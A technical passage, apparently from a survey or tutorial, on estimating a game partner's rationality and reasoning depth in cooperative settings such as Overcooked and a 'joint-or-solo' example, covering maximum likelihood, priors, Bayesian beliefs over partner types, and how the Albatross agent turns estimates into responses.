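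High values of τ are therefore hard to tell apart. In joint-or-solo with the joint job as reference, a partner with τ = 2 idles about once in 3,000 moves, and a partner with τ = 10 practically never does. An episode of ordinary length would be too short to tell them apart, but the ego agent should take the joint job with either.

### Flawless records and priors

If the partner has helped every time, the derivative is positive at every τ, so raising τ always makes the record more likely and the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The same happens with more than two actions if the partner always picks the best one. If the partner always picks the worst, the estimate is minus infinity.

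The problem is well known in logistic regression, the standard model for binary outcomes. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) illustrates it with basketball results from a period in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games. The true maximum likelihood estimate of the team's ability relative to the San Antonio Spurs was minus infinity, but standard software gave −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning.

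Albatross avoids infinite values by clipping the estimate to the allowed range. Bisection does this automatically, because if the partner has made no mistakes, it keeps the upper half every time and ends at τ = 10. But the clipped estimate can still be unreasonable after only a few actions. In joint-or-solo, a single help gives an estimate of 10, and a single idle gives 0. Five helps in a row also give 10, although a partner who helps only 75% of the time has a 24% chance of producing that run.

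A prior, which describes how plausible each τ was before the partner moved, solves this problem. The estimator adds the logarithm of the prior to l(τ) and maximises the sum. Reverdy and Leonard describe this method, known as maximum a posteriori estimation. One option that requires no knowledge of past partners is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Kosmidis and Firth prove that it always gives finite estimates in logistic regression, and that it pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. In joint-or-solo it amounts to adding half a move to each count:

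estimate of τ = ¼ ln((h + ½)/(i + ½))

| Record | Clipped maximum likelihood | With Jeffreys prior | Chance of help with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 help, 0 idles | 10 | 0.27 | 75% |
| 5 helps, 0 idles | 10 | 0.60 | 92% |
| 16 helps, 4 idles | 0.35 | 0.32 | 79% |

The prior changes the estimates from the short records a lot but barely changes the estimate from the long one. Mahlau and colleagues leave priors to future work, suggesting, for example, one based on an online leaderboard. Albatross still needs a value of τ before it has seen any moves, and the example in the published code, ymahlau's *Albatross* repository, sets this initial value to 5.

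Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn that a prior can also mislead, because one that favours values above zero raises the lowest estimates, so a player who chooses at random would seem slightly rational. When they compared three priors in an earlier version of their analysis, the average estimates differed by at most 0.05. Instead of making a single estimate, one can keep a probability for each of several types of partner.

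### How quickly the estimate settles

Mahlau and colleagues tracked the estimate while Albatross played Overcooked with a behaviour-cloned partner, a policy trained to imitate recorded human play. Across the five kitchens, the estimate took between 10 and 30 of an episode's 400 steps to stabilise. They warn that Albatross may not be suitable for games even shorter than Tron, a version of Battlesnake in which every snake grows each turn and games last at most 24 steps.

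A stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate. After 16 helps and 4 idles in joint-or-solo, another help raises the estimate from 0.35 to 0.36, and another idle lowers it to 0.29. Both changes are less than half the standard error of 0.14. The estimate settles because each new move is a smaller share of the record, which happens even if the early moves were unrepresentative.

Short records also tend to make the partner look too rational. Reverdy and Leonard simulated a softmax player 100 times, with a true parameter of 4 and ten options with random values. With fewer than about 50 choices, the average estimate was above 4. With more than about 100, the spread of the estimates matched the standard error. The bias is upwards because helping more often than expected raises the estimate by more than helping less often lowers it. In joint-or-solo, a partner who helps 80% of the time is expected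 to help 16 times out of 20. If it helps 18 times, the estimate is 0.20 too high, but if it helps 14 times, the estimate is only 0.13 too low.

These calculations assume that the choices are independent once the payoffs are known. But a cook who sets off for the wrong dispenser may take six wrong steps because of one bad decision, and each step enters the likelihood as a separate mistake. Thirty steps in Overcooked may contain only a few separate decisions, which would make the usual standard error too small. Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out that learning within a game also violates the independence assumption.

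### Partners who do not follow the softmax rule

Mahlau and colleagues write that the estimate for the behaviour-cloned partner converges to its "true temperature", but they don't define the term. When the partner is the proxy model, the true τ is the number given to the network as input. The behaviour-cloned partner has no such input, and its training doesn't make it follow a softmax over payoffs.

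The estimate is still meaningful when no parameter value reproduces the data, because maximum likelihood then converges to the value whose predictions are closest to the data in KL divergence (*MLE under model misspecification*, Stanford lecture notes, 2016). For the softmax rule, this is the τ at which the rule's expected payoff matches the partner's actual average payoff over the states the pair visits. This value therefore depends on the kitchen and on the ego agent's behaviour, since both affect which states arise. Mahlau and colleagues note that the behaviour-cloned partner plays better in some states than in others, so the best estimate differs between episodes.

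The usual standard error is also wrong in this case. For 100 choices by the cook who picks the best action 20% of the time and the second-best 80%, the estimate is again 1.85, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.37. The sandwich estimator, a corrected formula in the Stanford notes, uses the observed variation in the cook's payoffs and gives 0.11. The estimate is more precise than the usual formula suggests, but it still describes the cook badly because it predicts useless actions that this cook never takes.

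Some of the recorded moves may not be the partner's own choices. Mahlau and colleagues removed the "stay" action from the behaviour-cloned partner, and their setup forces a random move when an agent has been stuck in one place for more than three steps. The estimate therefore describes this modified partner rather than the people it was trained to imitate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a more serious case in their data. A length limit had caused some language models to return empty answers, and the software had silently replaced these with fixed actions.

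The fitted τ can still be useful even if it isn't a property of the partner. Mahlau and colleagues also gave Albatross a fixed τ as input instead of the running estimate. In four of the five kitchens, reward was highest when this input was close to what they call the true temperature.

### Human choices in a laboratory game

Researchers also use this estimator to measure how rational people's choices are in experiments. Roth, Reig and colleagues (*A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, 2019) had 40 people play 35 rounds of a competitive game against a humanoid robot. In each round, the player chose one of eight gates, receiving a reward if it was unguarded and a penalty if it was guarded. The screen showed the probability of a guard at each gate, so the researchers could calculate the expected payoffs without assuming a reference policy. Half of the players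 heard encouraging remarks from the robot, and the other half heard discouraging ones.

Roth and colleagues pooled the choices within each group and fitted one rationality parameter to each group by maximum likelihood. They got 0.58 for the encouraged players and 0.51 for the discouraged ones, and concluded that discouragement made people play less rationally. At these values, one extra point of expected payoff makes a gate 1.8 times as likely to be chosen by encouraged players and 1.7 times as likely by discouraged ones. An earlier study of online players of the same game had found 0.77.

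The difference between 0.58 and 0.51 is weak evidence that the remarks had an effect, because Roth and colleagues give no standard errors for these estimates. Some of the players returned for a second session with the opposite kind of remark. In this subgroup, the estimate for those encouraged first rose from 0.23 to 0.30 when the robot discouraged them, and the estimate for those discouraged first rose from 0.39 to 0.49 when it encouraged them. The discouraged players in this subgroup therefore had the higher estimate in the first session, by 0.16, which is more than the 0.07 that Roth and colleagues attribute to the remarks.

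Both estimates rose in the second session, possibly because players had practiced. The fitted values also tended to increase over successive blocks of five rounds within the first session, even though players saw their results only at the end. A single estimate for all 35 rounds averages over this improvement.

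## Estimating reasoning depth, or keeping a belief over several partner types

Maximum likelihood gives a single value of τ, which can be far off when estimated from only a few actions. An alternative is to assign a probability to each of several descriptions of the partner. These descriptions may be values of τ, depths of reasoning, sets of abilities, or tasks the partner could be working on.

### A belief over values of τ

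Let b(τ) be the probability that the ego agent gives to each value of τ on a list, or grid. The probability that the partner has a given τ and also takes action a is b(τ)P(a | τ), where P(a | τ) comes from the softmax rule. Dividing by the total probability of a under all the values gives Bayes' rule:

new b(τ) = b(τ) P(a | τ) / Σ b(τ′) P(a | τ′)

After many moves, the belief is proportional to the starting belief times exp(l(τ)), where l is the log-likelihood. This uses the same evidence as maximum likelihood, but the ego agent keeps a distribution over τ instead of only the value that maximizes l.

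Take joint-or-solo with the joint job as the reference, and a grid of 0, 0.25 and 1. A partner with these values helps 50%, 73% and 98% of the time. If the three start out equally likely, the belief develops like this:

| Record | τ = 0 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 1 | Predicted chance of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moves | 33% | 33% | 33% | 74% |
| 1 help | 23% | 33% | 44% | 79% |
| 5 helps | 3% | 18% | 79% | 92% |
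| 5 helps, 1 idle | 18% | 64% | 19% | 74% |
| 16 helps, 4 idles | 3% | 97% | under 1% | 73% |

After the partner helps once, the prediction rises from 74% to 79%, whereas clipped maximum likelihood would jump to τ = 10 and predict near-certain help. In the last row, the partner has helped 80% of the time, but no value on the coarse grid predicts 80%, so the belief concentrates on the closest value and predicts 73%, which is below the 75% needed for the joint job. With a fine grid, the prediction would be about 80%.

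The spacing of the grid also affects the initial prediction. In this game, nearly all the values on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 10 imply near-certain help, so the predicted chance of help is 98% before the partner has moved. Choosing values whose predicted chances of help are evenly spaced avoids this.

With a grid, the ego agent can also take P(a | τ) directly from the proxy model's policy at each value of τ, so these probabilities account for the effect of τ on future payoffs. Albatross's bisection can't safely do this because it needs a log-likelihood with a single peak.

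### Forgetting old moves

Bayes' rule in this form assumes that τ never changes. A partner who learns the game or gets tired violates that assumption, and a long record then makes the belief slow to react. One remedy is to flatten the old belief a little before each update:

new b(τ) ∝ b(τ)^(1−f) P(a | τ)

Here f is a forgetting rate between 0 and 1. The log-likelihood of a move made k steps ago is multiplied by (1 − f)^k, so older moves count less. *Lévy walks derived from a Bayesian decision-making model in non-stationary environments* (2020) also adds a forgetting rate to Bayes' rule, which reduces to the ordinary rule when the rate is zero.

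Suppose a partner plays at random for 20 moves, alternating between helping and idling, then learns the game and helps every time. On the three-value grid, the ordinary update takes 82 more moves to make τ = 1 the most likely value, while the forgetting update with f = 0.1 takes 14. If a partner instead helps 20 times and then tires, alternating between idling and helping, the ordinary update takes 61 moves to make τ = 0 the most likely value, and the forgetting update takes 11.

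The drawback is that the belief never becomes very precise. With f = 0.1, the weights on all past moves add up to at most 10, so the belief can't be much more precise than 10 fresh moves would make it, and even 20 moves were too few in the earlier example.

*Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) adjusts the forgetting rate after every move, in the direction that would have made the latest move more probable. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) instead treats a human player's depth of reasoning as a hidden state that can change between rounds, and keeps a belief over the current depth and the four parameters that govern the changes. This method learns more from the record if people do change in the assumed way, but it has to estimate more quantities from the same moves.

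### Reasoning order

Reasoning order is the number of steps of "I think that you think" that an agent carries out before acting. An agent of order 0 treats its partner as part of the environment and picks the action that looks best in the current state. An agent of order 1 assumes that its partner has order 0, predicts the partner's action and picks the best response to it. An agent of order 2 assumes that its partner has order 1. In general, for any order k above 0,

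action of order k = the a that maximises Q(s, predicted action of an order k − 1 partner, a)

where Q is the expected future reward in state s. The formula contains no mistakes at all. Two agents can both be perfectly reliable at maximising and still choose differently because they expect different things of each other.

The idea of inferring a partner's order from its moves goes back to *Game Theory of Mind* by Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008). They used the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a valuable stag together or a less valuable rabbit alone. They numbered the orders from 1, so their first order corresponds to order 0 above. In their simulations, pairs of first-order hunters went for the rabbit, while pairs of high-order hunters went for the stag.

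The method calculates the probability of the partner's moves so far under each candidate order, then applies Bayes' rule. Yoshida and colleagues use a softmax for the move probabilities, so a move that is unlikely under an order makes that order less probable without ruling it out. The best reply to a partner of order k is to play at order k + 1. If both players kept doing this, their orders would rise without limit, so each player has an upper bound on the order it can attribute to the other.

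In simulations with fixed orders, it took about 60 moves to identify the correct order, because the hunters' first steps led towards both the rabbit and the stag and so carried little information. When the simulated hunters adapted to each other, they identified each other's order after about 20 moves. Hunters of the fourth order and above valued positions almost identically, so no realistic number of moves would distinguish those orders.

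Yoshida and colleagues then had six people play 40 rounds each with computer hunters, one of the first order and one of the fifth. A rabbit was worth 10 points to the hunter who caught it, a stag was worth 20 points to each hunter, and each move lost the player a point. A model in which people infer the partner's order and respond one order above it explained their moves better than a model with a fixed order. The most likely upper bound on the order was 5. But the computer never played above the fifth order, so people had no reason to go higher, and six players are too few to say much about people in general.

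Yoshida and colleagues point out that such behaviour has a second explanation, because a hunter who values the other's reward can play exactly like a sophisticated one without reasoning about others at all. This ambiguity largely disappears in a common-payoff game, because the players share one score.

The follow-up study, *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games*, measured brain activity during a stag hunt with a computer partner. According to the review *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging*, the computer's sophistication changed occasionally, and nobody told the players they faced a computer. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked uncertainty about the partner's strategy, and activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex tracked the depth of the strategy in use. This fits the idea that people track their uncertainty as well as their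 best guess.

### Why equal orders can collide forever

Two hunters who reason at the same high order do well in the stag hunt, where both want to make the same choice. Equal orders are a problem in games that reward players for choosing differently. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road and swerve to the same side.

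Their simplest test is a repeated game with two options, A and B. Both players get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Suppose that both have just chosen A, and that each remembers only the other's last choice:

| Order | Expects the partner to play | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A again | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |

Two agents of order 0 both switch to B, collide there, and both switch back. Two agents of order 1 each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A. Agents of order 2 switch, as agents of order 0 do, so a pair with orders 0 and 2 also collides in every round. An agent of order 1 succeeds with a partner of order 0 or 2 because it stays while its partner switches, and after that neither has a reason to change.

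More careful play makes these collisions more frequent. Two flawless players of the same order always make the same choice and score 0 over 15 rounds, while two players who toss coins choose differently half the time and would average 37.5 points.

An estimator that considers only τ can make a partner of order 1 look random. If it assumes that the partner expects the ego agent to repeat its last choice, the partner seems to pick the worse action after every collision, and the partner's estimated τ falls to zero. The ego agent averages 2.5 points a round with a truly random partner whatever it does, but with a partner of order 1 it could get 5 by switching.

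### An agent that infers its partner's order

Mu and colleagues first measured how much the orders matter. They built agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 from the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct and ran every pairing 30 times. They used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes the model's choices nearly deterministic. The agents played the two-option game over 15 rounds, two navigation games on a grid, and Overcooked in a symmetrical kitchen. The two-option game started from a collision so that agents couldn't succeed by luck in the first round. In the table, a matched pair has orders that differ by exactly one.

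| Test | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, memory of one round (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Two options, memory of earlier counts (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| First grid game (steps, limit 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30 |
| Second grid game (steps, limit 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 44 to 51 | 84 to 100 |

The adaptive agent keeps three hypothetical partners, one of each order. At every step, each of them predicts what the real partner will do. The agent adopts one prediction, chooses an action that fits it, observes the real move and updates the record of each hypothetical partner. Mu and colleagues tried two rules for choosing among the predictions:

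- Follow-the-Leader counts each hypothetical partner's wrong predictions and always trusts the one with the fewest.
- Hedge starts every hypothetical partner with a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by exp(−1), about 0.37, after each wrong prediction. It then picks one at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.

Hedge is closely related to the grid belief. In a game with two options, its weights match a Bayesian belief over orders that assumes the partner deviates from its order 27% of the time. That rate is high for agents that hardly ever deviate, and it makes Hedge slower to commit.

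In the one-round-memory game, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners of orders 0 and 2, and 70 with partners of order 1. The 5-point difference equals one lost round, which a wrong first guess would cause. Hedge scored between 70 and 73. In Overcooked, both rules took between 44 and 58 steps with the fixed partners, close to the times of matched pairs.

The difference between the rules is much larger when two adaptive agents meet. Two Follow-the-Leader agents score 0 in the one-round-memory game because they change their estimates at the same time, even though each estimate is reasonable given the moves. If both start by assuming that the other has order 0, both expect a switch, so both stay. An order-1 agent would stay, so both now assume the other has order 1, expect it to stay again, and switch. All three hypothetical partners then have one error each, and the cycle starts again.

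Two Hedge agents average 68 points because their random choices break the symmetry. With equal starting weights, each agent expects a switch with probability 2/3 and a stay with probability 1/3, so they choose differently in the first round 4 times out of 9. After that, they can keep their places. The two grid games show a similar gap. Pairs of Follow-the-Leader agents averaged 21 and 27 steps, while pairs of Hedge agents averaged 8 and 9. In Overcooked, both took about 51 steps.

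In one Overcooked episode, the cooks' movements don't interfere through step 4, so the agent learns nothing about its partner's order. At step 5, both cooks approach the pot. A partner of order 0 walks into the contested square, while a partner of order 1 expects the agent to move there and waits. The agent infers the order from this move, and on the next step it yields if the order is 0 and goes first if it is 1.

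### How far the result extends

The fixed-order partners were an easy test for the estimator because they ran on the same language model as the hypothetical partners. One of the three candidates was therefore always an almost exact copy of the real partner, whereas an unfamiliar partner may not match any of them.

Mu and colleagues also tried a game with three options that still awards 5 points for different choices, and raised the sampling temperature to 0.9 to make the agents noisier. With a memory of one round, mismatched pairs then scored 41 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74. Random play would average 50. Pairs with orders 1 and 2, which are matched, averaged only 47 in one seating and 61 in the other, so being matched no longer guaranteed a good score. With three options, two replies work against any choice, and noise breaks up repeated collisions. Because the experiment changed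 both at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

When different types of agent played with one another in the Overcooked kitchen, the adaptive agent took an average of 48.1 steps using Follow-the-Leader and 49.2 using Hedge. An agent from population-based training, in which many learning agents practise together, took 49.1. The adaptive agent did about as well without any training in the kitchen. Agents with a fixed reasoning order took between 56 and 65 steps.

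The adaptive agent mostly classified the population-trained agent as order 0, giving order 0 an average weight of 0.80 under Follow-the-Leader and 0.55 under Hedge. These weights show only that order 0 predicted the population-trained agent's moves better than the other two candidates did, though Mu and colleagues conclude that such agents don't really reason about their partners.

Mismatched orders may also matter less when both agents can learn. *Theory of Mind* simulates pairs of agents in battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different meeting points. The agents predicted each other well unless both had order 0 or both had order 1, and they benefited from having a more sophisticated partner. But in hide and seek, a competitive game, more sophisticated agents fooled less sophisticated opponents.

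### Depth and mistakes together

A real partner can reason to a certain depth and also make mistakes. To account for both, the belief can be extended to a grid with a probability for each combination of order and τ. At τ = 0, partners of every order play at random and can't be told apart, so a partner's moves reveal its order only if it is fairly reliable.

Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, fitted a model with both features to 553 people who played variants of rock-paper-scissors. A level-0 player tends to repeat recent choices, and older ones fade from memory. Each higher level plays a softmax response to the level below. An adaptive player updates a belief over the opponent's level with Bayes' rule, then responds noisily to the whole belief. Another parameter sets how strongly the player reacts to evidence about the opponent's level.

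This model predicted people's choices better than reinforcement learning, fictitious play and several other alternatives. About 78% of the people who played against computer opponents fixed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds worked out the right level. Those opponents used a simplified version of the same model, which may have favoured the model in the comparison, but it also predicted choices better than the alternatives when people played each other. In this game players try to outwit each other, so people may not track a teammate's depth as closely.

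### Abilities the partner lacks

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single number with a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as picking things up in the kitchen or washing them in the bathroom. If a partner lacks an ability, any action that needs it leaves the world unchanged. Because the list describes the partner, not the task, the ego agent can reuse it in the next task.

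Calculating the probability of the partner's behaviour under every possible list of abilities would be too slow, so the method uses approximate Bayesian computation. It draws 500 lists at random, plans how the pair would do the task under each one, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what actually happened. It infers that the partner has an ability if more than half of the kept lists include it.

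In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the error in the estimated abilities was close to zero after five tasks. The simulated human could overrule the robot when their plans conflicted, and at first did so for about 75% of the robot's actions. That share fell below 30% with a fairly capable partner and below 5% with a very limited one. In Overcooked, the agent still misjudged about 18% to 20% of the abilities after five tasks. It assigned its partner fewer impossible jobs, but two of the three partner types overruled it almost as often as before. An agent can know what its partner is able to do and still not know which of several good plans the partner will follow.

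The method worked less well on people. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 Overcooked episodes from 15 participants, with certain actions blocked. The basic method rarely found a planned episode that resembled the real one, so it often learned nothing. A version that compares each list with up to 50 different plans reduced the error for the three types of restriction from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39%, and from 46% to 27%.

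That is a clear improvement over the basic method, but not necessarily over simply assuming that a partner can do everything. Of the 10 abilities the study lists, a partner who can't handle the three vegetables lacks three, and so does one who can't handle the two plates or deliver. The assumption would therefore give an error of 30% for these partners, about the same as the better version's 29% and 27%.

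### Types defined by current task or habit

A partner type can also be the partner's current job. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Overcooked-style kitchens that uses a language model to choose its next job, such as chopping or plating. A separate Bayesian module estimates the partner's current job by calculating how likely the partner's recent moves would be under each possible job, using the agent's own movement controller as a stand-in for the partner's. The module uses only a short window of recent moves, which is another form of forgetting, and bases its prior on a count of the jobs the partner has already done.

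The agent interrupts its own work only if the partner's moves are improbable under an estimate of the partner's job that had been stable and in which the agent had high confidence. This rule made more difference than the accuracy of the estimate. In the most open kitchen, the agent identified the partner's job 79% of the time, compared with 78% for ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent. But when their estimates were right, ProAgent still chose or continued an unsuitable job 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent.

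With one group of partners in that kitchen, the agent replanned twice per episode and earned 1,533 points. With simpler triggers, such as replanning every ten steps, it earned between 1,480 and 1,510 points but replanned 43 to 169 times. The Bayesian agent did less well compared with agents trained for these kitchens, beating both trained baselines in only two of nine settings. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone, it averaged at most 45 points. Goel and colleagues blame the language model's planning more than the belief.

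Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, instead define types by compatibility. They group training partners that score well with one another, train a specialist response for each group, and choose among the specialists during play. With the whole kitchen visible, this matched or beat a single all-purpose response in six of seven layouts. They also tested choosing the specialist with a Bayesian belief, which matched the actions of the stranger's own training partner more often but scored lower on average. This can happen because a few disagreements at critical moments can lower the score more than many trivial ones.

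### When the explanation changes the response

Suppose a partner in joint-or-solo idles ten times in a row. A partner who can't help would always idle. A softmax partner who expects the joint job helps at least half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of idling all ten times. Even if the ego agent initially thought that only 1% of partners are unable to help, inability would now be about ten times as likely as carelessness. The ego agent should then take the solo job and stop testing. The partner may still be excellent at other tasks. In a kitchen, for example, the ego agent should take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the partner.

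If the partner has helped five times and idled five times, inability no longer plausibly explains the idling. The partner may be choosing at random, or it may be a careful player who expects the ego agent to take the solo job. Such a player gains nothing by helping, so under softmax it also helps half the time. Each move has the same probability under both explanations, so further observation can't distinguish them while the partner's expectation stays the same.

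The ego agent can tell the two explanations apart by taking the joint job for a few rounds where the partner can see it. A careful partner should come to expect this and start helping, while a random one will carry on as before. While the partner helps only half the time, each of these rounds earns an average of 2 points instead of 3, so a four-round trial loses 4 points on average. If the partner then becomes reliable, each later round earns 4 points instead of 3. If the two explanations are equally likely, the trial raises the expected total when more than eight rounds remain afterwards.

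## Turning the estimate into a response

Albatross chooses its action with a second neural network, the response model, which takes the current state and the estimate of τ and returns a probability for each of the ego agent's actions. The response it should learn depends on whether the partner already knows how the ego agent plays.

### Replying to a partner in logit equilibrium

Mahlau and colleagues train the response model towards what they call a Smooth Best Response Logit Equilibrium (SBRLE). Each partner has its own τ and plays as it would in a logit equilibrium where everyone had that τ. The ego agent replies with a softmax over its expected payoffs, using a response parameter τ_R:

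π_ego(a) ∝ exp(τ_R u(a, partners' policies))

The designer fixes τ_R before training, and it doesn't change with the estimate. If τ_R equals the τ of a single partner, the result is an ordinary logit equilibrium. As τ_R grows without limit, the reply approaches an exact best response.

In joint-or-solo, a partner with τ = 0.65 helps 80% of the time in the logit equilibrium, so the joint job is worth 3.2 and the solo job 3. With τ_R = 10, the value Mahlau and colleagues give for a Battlesnake tournament, the ego agent takes the joint job with probability σ(10 × 0.2), or 88%. The partner doesn't react and still acts as if its teammate were as error-prone as itself and took the joint job only 53% of the time.

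### When the partner knows the policy

The Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium (QSE) makes the opposite assumption. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, define the QSE for a rational leader and a follower who plays a smooth best response to the leader's actual policy:

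π_ego = the π that maximises u(π, SBR(π, τ))

The ego agent can therefore influence how often the partner helps. Suppose that the partner has τ = 0.4. In the logit equilibrium it helps 68% of the time, so the SBRLE reply with a high τ_R is the solo job. If the partner knows that the ego agent will always take the joint job, it helps with probability σ(1.6), or 83%, and the QSE policy is the joint job. The average scores per round are:

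| Ego agent's policy | Partner doesn't know the policy | Partner knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Solo job (SBRLE) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Joint job (QSE) | 2.72 | 3.33 |

The SBRLE and the QSE lead to different job choices for any τ between about 0.27 and 0.55. Mahlau and colleagues chose the SBRLE because a partner cannot know the ego agent's policy when they first meet. In repeated play the partner can observe that policy, so the QSE becomes the better description.

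How soon this happens depends on the policy. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies followers who estimate the leader's policy from the frequencies of its past actions. For a softmax follower, it proves that the leader's loss from being imperfectly known shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the number of interactions. If the leader always takes the same action, the loss disappears after one interaction. In joint-or-solo, a follower of this kind would help 83% of the time from the second round on if the leader always chose the joint job. Two rounds of the joint job would then earn 2.72 + 3.33 = 6.05, more than the 6 from working alone.

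Random policies take longer to learn. In an example from Karabag and colleagues, a car that stops for a pedestrian slightly more than half the time earns about 1 per encounter if the pedestrian knows this. If the pedestrian has seen the car only once, the car earns about −1.5 on average, because half the time the pedestrian has just seen it drive on and steps out. A kitchen poses a similar problem even with a predictable cook, because the partner must learn what the cook does in many states, most of which it has seen rarely or never. The SBRLE is therefore more plausible early in an episode, and the QSE after many episodes together.

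The QSE is also harder to compute. Every change to the ego agent's policy changes the partner's response, so the score can have several local maxima. Milec and colleagues prove that computing a QSE is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even zero-sum ones. The SBRLE fixes the partner's policy first, so the ego agent faces an ordinary decision problem. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) extends the QSE to games with many steps, in which the leader also has to learn the follower's rewards from the follower's choices.

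Commitment matters as well as knowledge. In what Milec and colleagues call a Quantal Nash Equilibrium, the ego agent plays a best response to the partner, the partner plays a smooth best response to the ego agent, and neither commits first. With τ = 0.4 in joint-or-solo, always working alone and always taking the joint job are both such equilibria. If the ego agent always works alone, the partner helps only half the time, so working alone is the best response. In *Commitment and Coordination in Boundedly Rational Interactions*, Černý presents commitment as a way for the rational player to steer play towards its preferred outcome.

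### Training the response model

Training starts once the proxy model is finished, and the proxy no longer changes. At the start of each episode, Albatross draws a separate τ for each partner. At every step it then searches ahead as in the proxy's training, but works out the policy differently:

1. The response model's value network estimates how good each simulated state is for the ego agent.
2. The proxy model predicts each partner's policy at that partner's τ. Weighting the estimated values by these predictions gives an expected payoff for each of the ego agent's actions.
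3. A softmax with parameter τ_R turns the payoffs into a policy.
4. Albatross stores the policy and value for the response network to learn, together with the partners' τ. The ego agent moves according to this policy, and the partners move according to the proxy.

The proxy supplies the partners' policies, so this search doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium or choose among several. Using the proxy to choose the partners' moves also exposes the network to situations that weak partners create and that highly rational self-play would rarely reach.

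During training, the response network always receives the τ used to generate the partner's moves, so it learns how to respond to a known τ but not how to act when the estimate may be wrong.

### Smooth and exact replies

An exact best response would earn at least as much as a smooth one if the payoffs were known exactly. During training, though, the payoffs are only estimates. As with the proxy's training targets, a small error can switch an exact response from one action to another, while a smooth response changes gradually. An exact response also isn't unique when two actions are tied, so the network may receive different targets for the same state.

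Mahlau and colleagues tested this in Cramped Room, an Overcooked kitchen with little space to move. Starting from the same proxy, they trained response models with smooth replies and with exact replies, using five random seeds each. The smooth version scored slightly better and varied less between seeds. This result comes from only one kitchen, but it agrees with the theory. Karabag and colleagues note that a softmax policy with parameter λ changes by at most λ times the change in payoffs.

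The smooth reply also loses some reward because it sometimes chooses worse actions. Černý proved that this loss is at most about (0.28 + 0.37(m − 2))/τ_R for a choice among m actions. With τ_R = 10, the limit is 0.03 for two actions and 0.175 for six. These limits apply to a single decision, so losses could add up over 400 steps.

### The loop during play

The ego agent and its partner move at the same time, so each action can depend only on the partner's earlier moves. For the first step, Albatross uses an initial value of τ. After each step, it recomputes the maximum-likelihood estimate from all the partner's actions so far. The response network takes the new estimate and the next state and outputs the policy for the next action. With several partners, Albatross keeps a separate estimate for each.

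The networks don't learn during play, so the estimates are the only record of how the partners have behaved. An estimate of 0.35 produces the same policy whether it comes from 20 moves or 200.

### When the estimator and the response disagree

The estimator and the response model make different assumptions about the teammate a partner expects. The estimator scores moves as if the partner expected a teammate with τ = 10, while the response model learns from proxy partners, which expect a teammate with the same τ as their own. The same τ can therefore imply different behaviour in the two models.

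A partner in joint-or-solo who has helped 16 times out of 20 has an estimated τ of about 0.35. If its true rate of help is 80%, the joint job is worth 3.2. But in the logit equilibrium at τ = 0.35, the partner helps only about 66% of the time, because it doubts that its teammate will take the joint job. An agent using the response model would therefore value the joint job at 2.63 and work alone for 3, even though the partner's record favours the joint job.

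More observations don't remove this error. A partner in logit equilibrium helps with probability p = σ(4τq), where q is the probability it gives to the joint job. Over a long record, the estimate approaches

¼ ln(p/(1 − p)) = ¼ × 4τq = τq

The estimator thus converges to τq instead of τ. It attributes all of the partner's idling to low rationality, when some of it comes from doubt about the teammate. If the response model then uses τq as the partner's τ, it allows for that doubt a second time:

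| Partner's τ | Actual rate of help | Estimate approaches | Help the proxy predicts | True value of the joint job | Job chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 80% | 0.35 | 66% | 3.20 | Solo |
| 0.80 | 87% | 0.48 | 72% | 3.48 | Solo |
| 1.00 | 94% | 0.68 | 81% | 3.75 | Joint |

The ego agent switches to the joint job only when the estimate exceeds ½ ln 3, which requires the partner to help more than 90% of the time. It should switch when the partner helps more than 75% of the time. If the partner's rate of helping is between 75% and 90%, the ego agent loses up to 0.6 points per round.

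The error can also reinforce itself if the partner adapts. A partner that notices the ego agent always works alone has no reason to prefer helping to idling, so under softmax it helps half the time. The estimator still counts each idle as a mistake. If 20 such moves follow the original 20, the record becomes 26 helps and 14 idles, and the estimate falls from 0.35 to 0.15.

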